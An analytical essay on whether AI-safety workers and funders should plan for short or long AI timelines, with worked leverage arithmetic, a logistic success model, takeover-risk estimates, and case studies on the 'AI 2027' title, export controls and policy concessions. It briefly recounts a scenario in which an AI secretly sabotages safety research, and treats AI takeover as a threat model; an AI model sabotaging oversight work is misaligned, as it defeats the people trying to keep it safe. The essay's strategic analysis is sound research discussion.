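People planning their work today don't know when very powerful AI will arrive or whether a pause will delay it. Many who work on AI safety plan mainly for short timelines, because they expect their work to count for more if AI arrives soon. Someone who expects work to count for more if AI arrives late can use the same leverage rule to argue for planning around long timelines, which makes long timelines a rival hypothesis.

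Suppose a graduate is choosing between testing today's AI models for dangerous behaviour and training for a career in government. If transformative AI arrives in two years, testing does 10 units of good and training does 1. If it arrives in fifteen years, testing does 4 units and training does 12. If the two dates are equally likely, testing is worth 7 units on average and training 6.5, so the graduate should choose testing. But if the tests go out of date so quickly that they do only 2 units of good in the later scenario, testing is worth 6 units and training is better. Neither option does any harm, so the choice depends on how much good each does at each date, and people who accept the leverage rule disagree about those amounts.

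### The case for short timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, advises people to plan for a wide range of arrival dates. He thinks those who work on AI safety may be undervaluing projects that take five years or more to produce results. Greenblatt replied in a comment that most people should still focus on short timelines because they are more neglected and more dangerous, and because it is easier to aim work at a world that has changed less.

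Neglect matters because of diminishing returns. The first people to study a problem can take the most promising projects, and later arrivals choose from what is left. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued on these grounds that people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, other things being equal. He expected more people to work on the later risks anyway. He thought society might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he considered them relatively unlikely.

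Suppose 2,000 people will have worked on preventing a takeover if AI arrives soon, and 8,000 if it arrives late. Suppose also that each doubling of this workforce does the same amount of good. Doubling the smaller group takes 2,000 more people and doubling the larger one takes 8,000, so an additional person does about four times as much good if AI arrives soon. The real ratio may have fallen since 2015 because the heads of leading AI companies now argue in public about slowing down, although public attention doesn't necessarily put more people to work on the problem.

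Useful projects are easier to choose when the future is predictable. A researcher who expects AI within two years can study the models that leading companies have already built and talk to the officials now in office, while someone preparing for 2035 has to guess what will replace them. Ord notes that there were no large language models nine years before his essay, and says that by 2035 different companies may lead the field and China may have its own advanced chip industry. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* makes a similar point about all threats to humanity's survival, arguing that we are short-sighted about future risks and so our efforts are better targeted at near ones. This is a strong reason to favour short timelines when choosing work that depends on particular models or officials. Predictability matters less for general skills, such as running an organisation,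 which are likely to be useful in either case.

The argument from danger is less straightforward. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, and that the chance of a takeover is 30% if it arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. The total chance of a takeover is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%, and early AI accounts for 6 of those 10 percentage points. Someone who wants to prevent a takeover therefore has good reason to look closely at early AI. But the figures don't show how much of the danger anyone could remove. Greenblatt says only that riskier situations offer more leverage for most kinds of work, and he adds that this depends on his views about how high the risk is and which work is best.

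He also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful, and usually to do little harm, if AI arrives late. He thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives early. In the graduate's case, this is the difference between testing that does 4 units of good in the later scenario and testing that does 2. Forethought's note on timelines partly supports this view, because a research community that forms to deal with early AI can move on to other problems if AI is late. But the note adds that people can't always postpone work for long timelines without loss.

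In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for a period when society is least ready. But he rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two.

### The case for long timelines

Extra years give people time to raise more money and recruit more colleagues. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a Forethought note cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that the number of effective altruists grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020. It also gives a growth rate of 24% for money committed to their causes, excluding the cryptocurrency company FTX. According to the note, resources could plausibly keep growing by about 10–25% a year. Over eight years, 10% annual growth would roughly double them, and 25% would multiply them by about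 six.

This growth doesn't necessarily increase anyone's leverage. Suppose a donor has $1,000 to give if AI arrives soon, or about $2,100 if it arrives eight years later, because their investments grow by 10% a year. Suppose also that total spending on safety grows sixfold over the same period, at 25% a year. If returns diminish as they did in the example of the 2,000 and 8,000 workers, each dollar does one sixth as much good after the delay. The donor's $2,100 achieves 36% of what $1,000 would have achieved if AI had arrived soon. On this assumption, a donor gains leverage from a delay only if their own resources grow faster than everyone else's.

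However, money spent later could have better uses. If AI systems could do safety research under reliable human control, a funder could employ thousands of equally capable AI workers at once, without recruiting or training them. Forethought thinks a long period of this kind is more likely if AI arrives late, because AI would then probably progress more slowly once it began to automate its own development. Returns might then diminish much more slowly than when a funder has to find more human researchers.

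Some work also takes years however much money is available, because one step has to finish before the next can begin. A politician may need to win a state office before running for a national one. A student who becomes interested in AI safety at school may need a decade of training before leading a research group. Forethought cites student outreach, support for junior politicians and the development of AI safety work in China as examples of projects that are useful mainly if timelines are longer.

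Ord has seen slow projects succeed. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities and had more than 10,000 members by 2026. He also recalls Allan Dafoe telling him about AI governance ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found the field. It now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that slow projects can have very large effects, but not how often they do, because Ord doesn't compare them with slow projects that failed.

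Ord uses a book to estimate how much value a slow project loses if AI might arrive before it is finished. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of the expected value it would have if AI were certain to arrive later. He acknowledges that the present neglect of AI safety is a separate and sometimes stronger reason to do direct work now. Allowing for both considerations, he guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time.

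Extra time could also improve the future that follows if people avoid an AI takeover. For example, a dictator could use obedient AI to seize power, and societies might need years to develop protections against that. Greenblatt has more sympathy for this argument than for any other in favour of long timelines. It works only if a large share of work aims at a better future as well as at preventing a takeover, and if such work has more leverage when AI arrives late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but says he is very uncertain about both.

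### Planning for the futures in which we survive

Pessimists have another reason to plan for long timelines. If humanity is almost certain to lose control of AI that arrives soon, preparing for it may be a waste of effort, and it may be better to prepare for futures that offer some hope. Card players call this "playing to your outs", meaning that a losing player should assume the cards they need will come.

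Ladish (2023), in *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, proposed a plan of this kind. He gave a 70% probability to AI more powerful than human civilisation arriving within 20 years, and assumed it would cause extinction if nobody had solved alignment. Even so, he suggested planning around a date about 30 years away, his rough estimate of the median arrival date in the futures where alignment succeeds.

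An example shows how the two dates can differ so much. Suppose AI has a 70% chance of coming early, in which case humanity has a 10% chance of surviving, and a 30% chance of coming late, in which case humanity has a 60% chance. The chance of early AI and survival is then 7%, and the chance of late AI and survival is 18%. Late AI therefore accounts for 18 of the 25 points, or 72% of the total chance of survival, although its initial probability was 30%.

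Jackson Wagner replied to Ladish that people have the most influence in marginal futures, where humanity barely solves alignment in time or barely reaches a necessary agreement. He compared this to voting, which matters most in a close election. Effort is wasted if disaster is certain and makes little difference if things will go well anyway.

Wagner's reply corrects a mistake in Ladish's method. A high chance of survival in some future doesn't mean a person can make much difference there. In the example, suppose that more work could raise the chance of surviving early AI from 10% to 12% but could not change the 60% chance of surviving late AI. All the leverage would then be in the early scenario, even though most of the futures in which humanity survives are ones with late AI.

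Ladish had a separate reason to expect long timelines in successful futures. He thought that in more than 80% of them, people would have gained over five extra years by agreeing not to build dangerous AI, or by using a more limited AI to help negotiate a delay. He concluded that the work was still urgent, because someone has to secure those extra years.

His point affects how we should define the hypotheses. The leverage formula works only if an action doesn't affect which hypothesis is true, but a campaign to delay AI is meant to change when AI arrives. One solution is to define each timeline by when AI would arrive if the person did nothing. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2028 and a treaty delays it until 2045, the campaign for the treaty had its leverage in a short-timeline case, even though the outcome looks like a long timeline.

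### A curve for the chance of success

A simple model expresses Wagner's point mathematically. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids an AI takeover, and let x measure how favourable the situation is, including the effort people make and how hard the problem turns out to be. The model assumes that:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. It appears in the title of Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. The curve is nearly flat when P is close to 0 or 1 and steepest when P is 50%. Its slope, which is how fast P rises as x increases, is P × (1 − P). If the same effort increases x by the same amount at either date, it has more leverage at the date where the slope is steeper.

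| Chance of success if AI is early | Chance of success if AI is late | Leverage if early | Leverage if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 90% | 0.24 | 0.09 |

For the pessimist in the first row, increasing x by 0.1 raises the chance of surviving early AI from 5% to about 5.5% and late AI from 50% to about 52.5%, so late AI offers more than five times as much leverage. For the optimist in the last row, the same increase raises the chance of surviving early AI from 40% to 42.4% and late AI from 90% to only 90.9%, so early AI offers more leverage.

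In every row, early AI is much more dangerous than late AI. Greenblatt's premise that short timelines are riskier is therefore compatible with either conclusion, as he seems to recognise when he says that his argument depends on his views about risk. When early AI has the lower chance of success, the model favours early AI if the two chances of success add up to more than 100%, and late AI if they add up to less. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one is more pessimistic.

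Optimists sometimes use the curve to encourage action. *Success without dignity* argues that luck could be enough to avoid a takeover and that "we aren't stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve", so every improvement helps. It places most of the burden of proof on people who think disaster is nearly certain. If its view also holds for early AI, the first row of the table is too pessimistic, and the case for short timelines is stronger.

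The model also has to allow for neglect. The earlier assumption that each doubling of the workforce does the same amount of good means that x rises by a fixed amount with each doubling. One more person's effect on P is then proportional to:

P × (1 − P) / W

where W is the number of people who have worked on the problem. With 2,000 people if AI is early and 8,000 if it is late, early leverage gains a factor of four. The optimist's case for short timelines becomes overwhelming, and the tie in the middle row becomes a fourfold advantage for early AI. The pessimist still favours late AI, but only narrowly, because four times 0.0475 is 0.19, compared with 0.25. Neglect would have to favour early AI by a factor of more than 5.3 to change the pessimist's mind.

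Most people aren't sure how hard alignment is, and this affects both which date they should plan for and what they should do if AI arrives early. Suppose someone thinks early AI is equally likely to be nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance of success, or manageable, with a 50% chance. The average slope is about 0.13, and almost all of it comes from the manageable case. This person should therefore plan for the manageable case, such as one in which existing safety methods nearly work.

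No one has data that could test the shape of the curve, because humanity has never faced an AI takeover. If the curve were a straight line, the same effort would have the same effect at every level of risk, and pessimism would make no difference to the comparison. The logistic curve is reasonable because a probability can't rise above 100% or fall below zero, so the effect of further effort has to shrink somewhere, but that doesn't imply that the curve is steepest at exactly 50%.

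### How good would the future be without a takeover?

The logistic model counts every future without a takeover as an equal success. MacAskill and Mia Taylor challenge this assumption in Forethought's note. They compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates its own research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They then multiply the probability of avoiding a takeover, S, by the value of the future if people avoid one, V:

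Expected value = S × V

The scale runs from 0, for a future after a takeover, to 1, for the best future people could achieve. Work that prevents a takeover raises S, and its benefit is the increase in S multiplied by V. Work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing people from using AI to stage a coup, raises V, and its benefit is the increase in V multiplied by S. Suppose S is 0.8 and V is 0.2. Raising S by 0.01 adds 0.002 to the expected value, while raising V by 0.01 adds 0.008. But improving V isn't necessarily the better project, because one increase might be much harder to achieve than the other.

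To estimate V, MacAskill and Taylor suppose that most of the possible value lies in futures close to the best one, and that reaching such a future requires four conditions. No group of fewer than 20 people can gain control of almost all the world's resources. No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, can seriously damage civilisation. Enough people with good values must have influence. Finally, those people must avoid fixing their values too early and be able to cooperate with people who have different ones. Each probability in the table assumes that the conditions above it are met. Taylor's estimate comes first and MacAskill's second.

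| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Good enough values have influence | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or cooperation | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, V | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

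MacAskill is much more pessimistic than Taylor about people's values, so his figures for V are far lower. This hardly affects the comparison between dates, which depends on the ratio of V at one date to V at the other. On Taylor's estimates, the future is worth 1.29 times as much (0.27 / 0.21) if AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027. On MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Someone who could reduce the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in 2035 would therefore have more leverage in 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than 1.29 points then, on Taylor's estimates, or 1.54 points, on MacAskill's.

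These thresholds can change the result of the logistic model. If the chance of success is 30% in 2027 and 80% in 2035, the slopes are 0.21 and 0.16, so the earlier date has a 31% advantage before accounting for neglect. This just meets the threshold on Taylor's estimates but falls short of it on MacAskill's.

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, but the note gives 0.14. With the corrected figure, the future is about 1.75 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario as in the 2045 scenario, instead of the stated 1.93. The order of the three dates stays the same.

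### Why the middle date comes out ahead

The main disadvantage of 2027 is the risk that a small group seizes power. Taylor estimates an 85% chance that the United States gains a decisive lead in that scenario and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining such a lead, with about a 50% chance that extreme concentration of power would follow. Adding 0.85 × 0.22 and 0.10 × 0.5 gives a risk of about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. She thinks the risk of an American coup falls to 10% by 2035, because progress will probably be slower and institutions better prepared.

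The main disadvantage of 2045 is the greater chance of a decisive Chinese lead, which Taylor puts at 50% by then, up from 30% in 2035. Ranking 2035 above 2045 therefore relies heavily on a forecast of international politics two decades ahead and on a judgement about how China would use its power. Both are hard to test, and someone who expects China to become more open, or the United States less so, could reasonably rank the dates differently.

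### Different advice for researchers and funders

Besides V, a person needs to know how much they could reduce the risk of takeover at each date, which MacAskill and Taylor don't calculate. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would do enough additional good on short timelines to pass the 29% and 54% thresholds, so they advise these people to focus on short timelines. Skilled people would be scarce if AI arrived in 2027, and nobody would have time to train many more.

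MacAskill and Taylor expect money to be less scarce if timelines are short. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well within a couple of years, because new organisations would need time to hire staff and begin work. A longer timeline lets funders expand gradually and perhaps pay for AI researchers. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. This advice seems sensible for very large donors. Someone with $50,000 could probably find a useful project to fund before 2027, so the difficulty of spending tens of billions gives them little reason to wait.

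MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover focus on timelines closer to 2045. Such improvements matter only if a takeover is avoided, and they think avoiding one is more likely if AI arrives later. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% when AI arrives in 2027 and 90% when it arrives in 2045, the same improvement in V is worth 1.5 times as much at the later date.

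People might be able to achieve a larger improvement in 2027, though. Many people in the AI safety community now work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, and could lose this influence if governments take control of AI development or if it moves to China. But later work would benefit from a better understanding of the problem. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure which effect is greater, so their advice relies on the higher chance of avoiding a takeover. With the figures above, someone who could achieve an improvement in V over 50% larger in 2027 than in 2045 should prefer the earlier date.

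Even the chance of avoiding a takeover may not rise steadily. Present AI systems learn from human writing and come to understand human values in detail, which may make them easier to align than systems that learn from scratch to win games. Later AI built by a different method could be more dangerous. MacAskill and Taylor consider this the best argument against their view that risk falls over time, but they think extra knowledge and preparation probably outweigh it.

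They warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rank short timelines first for V. Before making the estimates, they expected V to be highest on long timelines because short ones seemed so chaotic. Small changes to Taylor's estimates would change the ranking. If she raised her 2027 estimate for good values from 57% to 65% and her estimate for avoiding failures of reflection or cooperation from 50% to 58%, V would be about 0.28 in 2027, slightly above its value in 2035. She calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", so a change of 8 percentage points in each is well within reasonable disagreement.

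## What goes wrong if we act on short timelines and AI arrives late?

Because these estimates are so uncertain, some people who now plan for AI by 2028 may still be waiting for it in 2035. Their work might have done less good than a slower project would have, or it might have left the world worse off than if they had done nothing. In the first case they have forgone some value, but only in the second has their work backfired.

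Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and an action aimed at early AI does 10 units of good if it does. The action's expected value then depends on its effect if AI is late:

| Effect if AI arrives late | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 2 units of good | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 |
| None | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| 1 unit of harm | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 |
| 4 units of harm | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 |

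A slow project that did no good if AI arrived early and 5 units of good if it arrived late would be worth 4 units, slightly more than the best result in the table. That is a reason to choose the slow project, but the action would still do good on average. It does more harm than good on average only if the late harm exceeds 2.5 units, a quarter of the early good. In general, if p is the probability of early arrival, the late harm has to exceed p / (1 − p) times the early good. At 50%, the late harm has to exceed the early good.

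Greenblatt replies that work based on short timelines usually transfers well to longer ones and does little harm there. If so, we give up little value and few actions backfire. He adds that people who focus on short timelines should still think about the downsides if AI arrives late. His reply is a generalisation, so it needs testing on particular actions.

### Policies that help at any date

Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405* (March 2025), wrote that he had so far advocated only policies that would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. He called these "no regret" actions and listed four:

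- building up independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI systems
- encouraging governments to monitor the economy more closely, so that they can see the changes AI causes
- investing in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- improving security at the leading AI companies

Greenblatt's reply fits most of this list. A statistics office that can detect job losses from AI in 2028 can also detect them in 2038. But Clark's label only covers regret about timing. More chips and electricity could bring advanced AI sooner, which is bad for anyone who wants more time for safety research, whether timelines are short or long. So a policy can be robust to timelines and still face another kind of mirror hypothesis.

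Clark had begun to worry that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027. In that case, he wrote, his four policies would almost certainly not be enough. He then described three stronger measures that people might regret if AI came late.

### Three measures that could provoke a reaction

The first measure is extreme security. A company could make it much harder for hackers or disloyal employees to steal its models, but this would make daily work there "extremely unpleasant and annoying".

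*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, illustrates why this might be worthwhile. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, summarised the plot in an interview with Filan (2026) for *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. China steals the leading American company's model in early 2027 and closes most of the gap. Later that year the American company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, but it has little time to slow down because China is only a few months behind.

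If AI arrives late, the company will have put up with years of inconvenience and slower progress. Clark also worries that companies will find extreme security so burdensome that they abandon it. A company that then returns to the security it would have had anyway has wasted effort but done no lasting damage. Extreme security backfires only if the company ends up less secure than that, perhaps because employees have come to see every precaution as paranoid. Clark does not claim that this would happen. Slower progress may even improve safety, unless a less careful competitor takes the lead. Much of the work would also carry over, since a secure data centre built for 2027 would still be useful in 2035.

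Clark's second measure is mandatory outside testing before a company releases a model. When he wrote, companies did such testing voluntarily. A legal requirement would slow development, and he feared a reaction like the one against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024.

The mirror hypothesis is that a premature law creates an organised opposition, which then blocks better laws when they matter. SB 1047 is weak evidence for this, because although that safety bill failed, California passed a narrower law on advanced AI the following year. Legislators can also reduce the harm from acting early by applying the requirement only to models above a certain level of ability. If progress is slow, few models will reach that level and few companies will have much reason to object. The tests would need updating by 2035, but the experienced testers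 and the legal authority would remain.

The third measure is to publicise or even demonstrate specific ways of misusing AI to get policymakers' attention. If the misuse doesn't follow, Clark says, those who gave the warning will look like Chicken Little, and policymakers will be less likely to heed the next warning. A demonstration could also give someone the idea of trying the misuse, but that danger exists whether AI arrives early or late.

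Lost attention is a more serious problem for Greenblatt's reply than the other two reactions. A warning about 2027 is of little use in 2035, and if people remember it as a false alarm, it could make a later, correct warning less effective. The damage would depend on how people respond to failed predictions.

### The title of *AI 2027*

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord worries that people who work on AI risk may have lost much of their influence by 2035, because years will have passed without the changes they talked about. He expects some of this to happen in 2027, since *AI 2027* is widely known and the press often reported it as a firm prediction.

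The forecasts behind *AI 2027* were later than its title suggests. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening.

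| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team wrote its first draft in early 2024. By publication it had moved to 2028, but 2027 was still his mode, the single year he thought most likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the launch that the team kept 2027 partly for this reason and partly because "it would be annoying to change". Lifland told Filan that moving the events by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting.

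A forecast's most likely year can be a poor choice for a title, because even that year may be unlikely. Kokotajlo's more recent forecast, which Ord reproduces, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. Ord remarks that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Critics on internet forums made similar objections to the title. One thought it gave up credibility in 2027 to get attention in 2025, and another would have preferred a date from 2028 to 2030. A third commenter replied that nobody will mind the title if AI is clearly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. But a later year would have made the title less likely to look wrong. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end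 of 2027. On that estimate, a title naming 2027 has about an 80% chance of looking wrong, while one naming 2030 would have about a 50% chance. Kokotajlo later said that *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been a better title.

The press made the problem worse. The AI Futures Project complains that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied it had been confident about 2027. Several outlets also compared the mode of the old forecasts with the median of newer ones, which exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved. *Inc* reported in its headline that an expert had predicted the end of humanity in 2027, but in the darker of the scenario's two endings, the AI systems don't kill people until 2030. The group's forecasts have since moved slightly the other way, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

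Lifland agrees that the title made people focus on the date more than the authors expected, and says that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the median. He still thinks the scenario did good overall. Many readers came to believe, correctly in his view, that AI could arrive quickly, and people who entered the field because of it probably understand the danger better than they would have otherwise. That understanding will still be useful if AI arrives in 2035, which supports Greenblatt. But a full estimate of the scenario's effect would also have to count the readers who stop listening in 2028 because AI hasn't arrived.

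### How much trust should a missed date cost?

Bayes' theorem gives a rough idea of how much trust a listener should withdraw from a forecaster if AGI arrives late. Suppose the listener trusts a forecaster and a sceptic equally. The forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the sceptic gives it 5%, so they give 60% and 95% to it not arriving by then. If it doesn't arrive, the listener's trust in the forecaster, relative to the sceptic, should fall from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95), or about 39%. But a listener who believes the forecaster was certain about 2027 will reduce it to zero, so most of the lost trust in this example comes from the misunderstanding.

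By the same arithmetic, a confident statement about a later date can be riskier than a tentative one about an early date. Ord quotes Amodei saying in February 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of highly intelligent people would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". That might mean a probability of 95%, while a sceptic might give the same event 30%. If 2030 then passes without such AI, a listener's trust in Amodei should fall from 50% to about 7%.

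Real listeners may be harsher or more forgiving than this. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions from each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and concludes that his estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers. That still leaves him an ordinary expert's share of attention. But this is one well-informed writer's judgement, and politicians who remember only that somebody once predicted doom might react quite differently. There is a plausible mechanism by which a missed date would discredit the whole field, but much less evidence about how large the effect would be.

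A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* expects effective altruists to lose some credibility for overestimating how near AGI is, but thinks that even a 10% chance of AGI from current methods is more than enough to justify their work. Under the break-even formula, a 10% chance of early AGI is enough only if the damage from being wrong is less than one ninth of the good done by being right. Research can probably meet that condition easily, since most of it makes no public predictions, but a publicity campaign built around a date might not.

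Predictions that AI is far away can fail too. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, before it fell to 2027 in late 2022. The move back to 2030 is small by comparison. If AI arrives in 2028, the people who told governments they had decades to prepare will also have lost credibility, and their advice will have done more harm than an embarrassing title.

### A fire alarm that somebody withdrew

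An early warning can be hard to judge, even years later. In April 2022, for example, after a week of impressive AI papers, a LessWrong user called on the leaders of effective altruism to pull a "fire alarm". The user saw a more than 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from becoming extremely dangerous, and wanted the movement to campaign among experts for limits on computing power. The user dismissed the risk of crying wolf, arguing that even if three years passed without a catastrophe, everyone would see how much the technology had changed society.

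One commenter answered that crying wolf is always a risk, and that the user hadn't named any event that could prove the forecast wrong. Another noted that the post contained no plan, and worried that the movement would use up its influence for nothing. A third expected governments to respond with hasty, badly aimed bans. Within days the user apologised for a rash post and withdrew the call for an alarm, but stood by the estimate of how soon human-level AI might arrive.

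Three years later, a reader returned to the discussion and argued that the post had been right, its critics had been wrong, and effective altruists would be in a better position if they had begun warning people in 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, about seven months after the retraction, and made AI a public issue without their help. Another reader agreed that the user had been right about the speed of progress but pointed out that the post had still not proposed a concrete action.

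The second reader seems right that a good forecast doesn't justify every response to it. The commenters who asked for a plan would have been right to do so whatever happened next. The forecast also can't be judged yet, because the user's seven years run until April 2029, and a 30% probability is compatible with either outcome. But the critics probably worried too much about credibility. AI has advanced so visibly since 2022 that a general warning from April of that year would now look perceptive, even though no catastrophe followed within three years. The post gave a range and a modest probability, so its credibility was less at risk than that of a forecast with a year in its title.

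### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, China will have had little time to make up for the chips it couldn't buy. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that by 2035 the controls may well have backfired, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to get good at it. He says the White House considered this effect when drafting the controls, but was thinking about shorter timelines.

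This would be outright damage, since the policy would strengthen the industry it was meant to hold back, but it wouldn't happen at every late arrival date. Suppose China would match the best foreign chips in 2040 without the controls and in 2034 with them. If AI arrives before 2034, the controls have kept China behind. If it arrives between 2034 and 2040, they have put China ahead of where it would otherwise have been. After 2040 they make little difference, because China would have caught up anyway. Assuming the benefit and the harm are equally large, the policy backfires on average only if AI is more likely to arrive between 2034 and 2040 than before 2034.

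Nobody can yet tell how close these invented dates are to the truth. China was already subsidising its chipmakers before 2022, so growth in their output doesn't show what the controls have caused. The controls are a mistake only to the extent that they bring forward the date when China catches up, and four years of experience can't establish where the industry will be after thirteen years. Ord's example is a conjecture, but its plausible mechanism makes it a better mirror hypothesis than an invented god.

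It is also the hardest case for Greenblatt's reply, because the policy helps if AI arrives early and does harm if it arrives late. Greenblatt himself is cautious about policies of this type. In a separate comment on the risk of a war over Taiwan, he called it "complex" whether a more adversarial American stance on AI would help or be counterproductive. Ord also mentions that an invasion of Taiwan by 2035 could deprive the West of its biggest source of chips. If China made its own chips, it might have less to lose from such a war, which would add to the harm if AI is late.

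### Deals with the people now in power

Ord advises those who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please the people who currently run companies and governments. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, much the same people will probably be making the decisions, and access to them could be extremely valuable. But by 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next.

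Time spent on officials who have since left office is mostly wasted, but a compromise that outlasts them can do damage. Suppose a safety organisation endorses a weak industry standard in 2026 to keep its access to a ministry. If AI arrives in 2028, that access may let it prevent a serious mistake. If AI arrives in 2035, the friendly officials are gone but the standard remains, and opponents of stricter rules can quote the organisation's endorsement. Ord thinks that by then unemployment could be in double digits and public feeling about AI could be very strong. Stricter rules might be politically possible for the first time, and the organisation's endorsement would help to block them.

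Greenblatt's claim about transfer doesn't help here, because if AI arrives late, the concession outlasts the access the organisation got in return. His advice that people who work on short timelines should keep longer ones in mind is more useful. The organisation could have kept most of its access while publicly supporting the standard only as a first step, or only for a fixed number of years.

### Slow work that nobody starts

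Planning for short timelines can also lead people to neglect work that takes years to produce results. Ord's examples include founding a research field or an organisation, doing foundational research, finishing a PhD, changing career, rising through a large institution and training promising students. He says most of these would achieve less than quicker alternatives over the next three years, but that they can be extremely valuable over a longer period.

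He nearly made this mistake himself. When he began *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, he wasn't sure he should write it because AGI might be too close. He now regards it as one of the best things he has done, since many people who work on these risks tell him it inspired them. After it came out, he assumed there was no time for another book, but he now thinks this reasoning was weaker than it seemed. He calculates that a five-year book project keeps 80% of its value if there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first.

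The result depends on whose probability one uses. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If a book would be useless after that point, its expected value is halved, so it is worth writing only if it would otherwise be at least twice as good as the best quick project. With Ord's probability, it would need to be only 1.25 times as good. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so some slow projects would meet either threshold. Neither threshold accounts for the extra value of direct work while few people are doing it.

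Delay is especially harmful to projects that grow. If a new field's number of researchers grows 20% a year, founding it five years later leaves it about 60% smaller at every later date while that growth lasts. If a community puts off all such projects because of short timelines, and AI still hasn't arrived by 2035, it can't make up the lost years of growth.

Even so, this is a missed benefit rather than damage. Someone who tests models in 2026 instead of founding a field hasn't made the world worse than if they had done neither. But a funder that closed a good training programme because it expected the students to graduate too late would do damage, since it would remove something that would have helped in 2035.

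Greenblatt's reply is most convincing against the milder version of this worry. People who work on urgent projects learn skills, and some will be experienced enough to lead research groups in 2035. But he doesn't think urgent work makes slower investments unnecessary. He has argued that building a community of people who care about the long-term future is "pretty underdone", because it has too little funding and status. He values it because flexible people who are determined to do good are useful in many situations, so this work should also transfer if AI arrives late.

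### Degrees, pensions and savings

Some of the harm from a wrong date falls on the people who believed it. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money "sometime in the next 3 years", because he gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by then. By January 2026 his median had moved to December 2030. Someone who had shared the earlier forecast and budgeted to run out of money in February 2027 would run out almost four years before the new date, and under the new forecast there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives even later.

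For a young person with marketable skills, a gamble like this may be reasonable even if early AI is unlikely. One effective altruist described leaving Google for a cryptocurrency start-up despite giving the industry less than a 20% chance of booming. They also described saving nothing for retirement in their early twenties, and said both had felt like comfortable risks. Such people can usually find another well-paid job, but they still lose the growth on money they could have saved. At 5% a year after inflation, $30,000 invested at 25 would be worth about $210,000 at 65.

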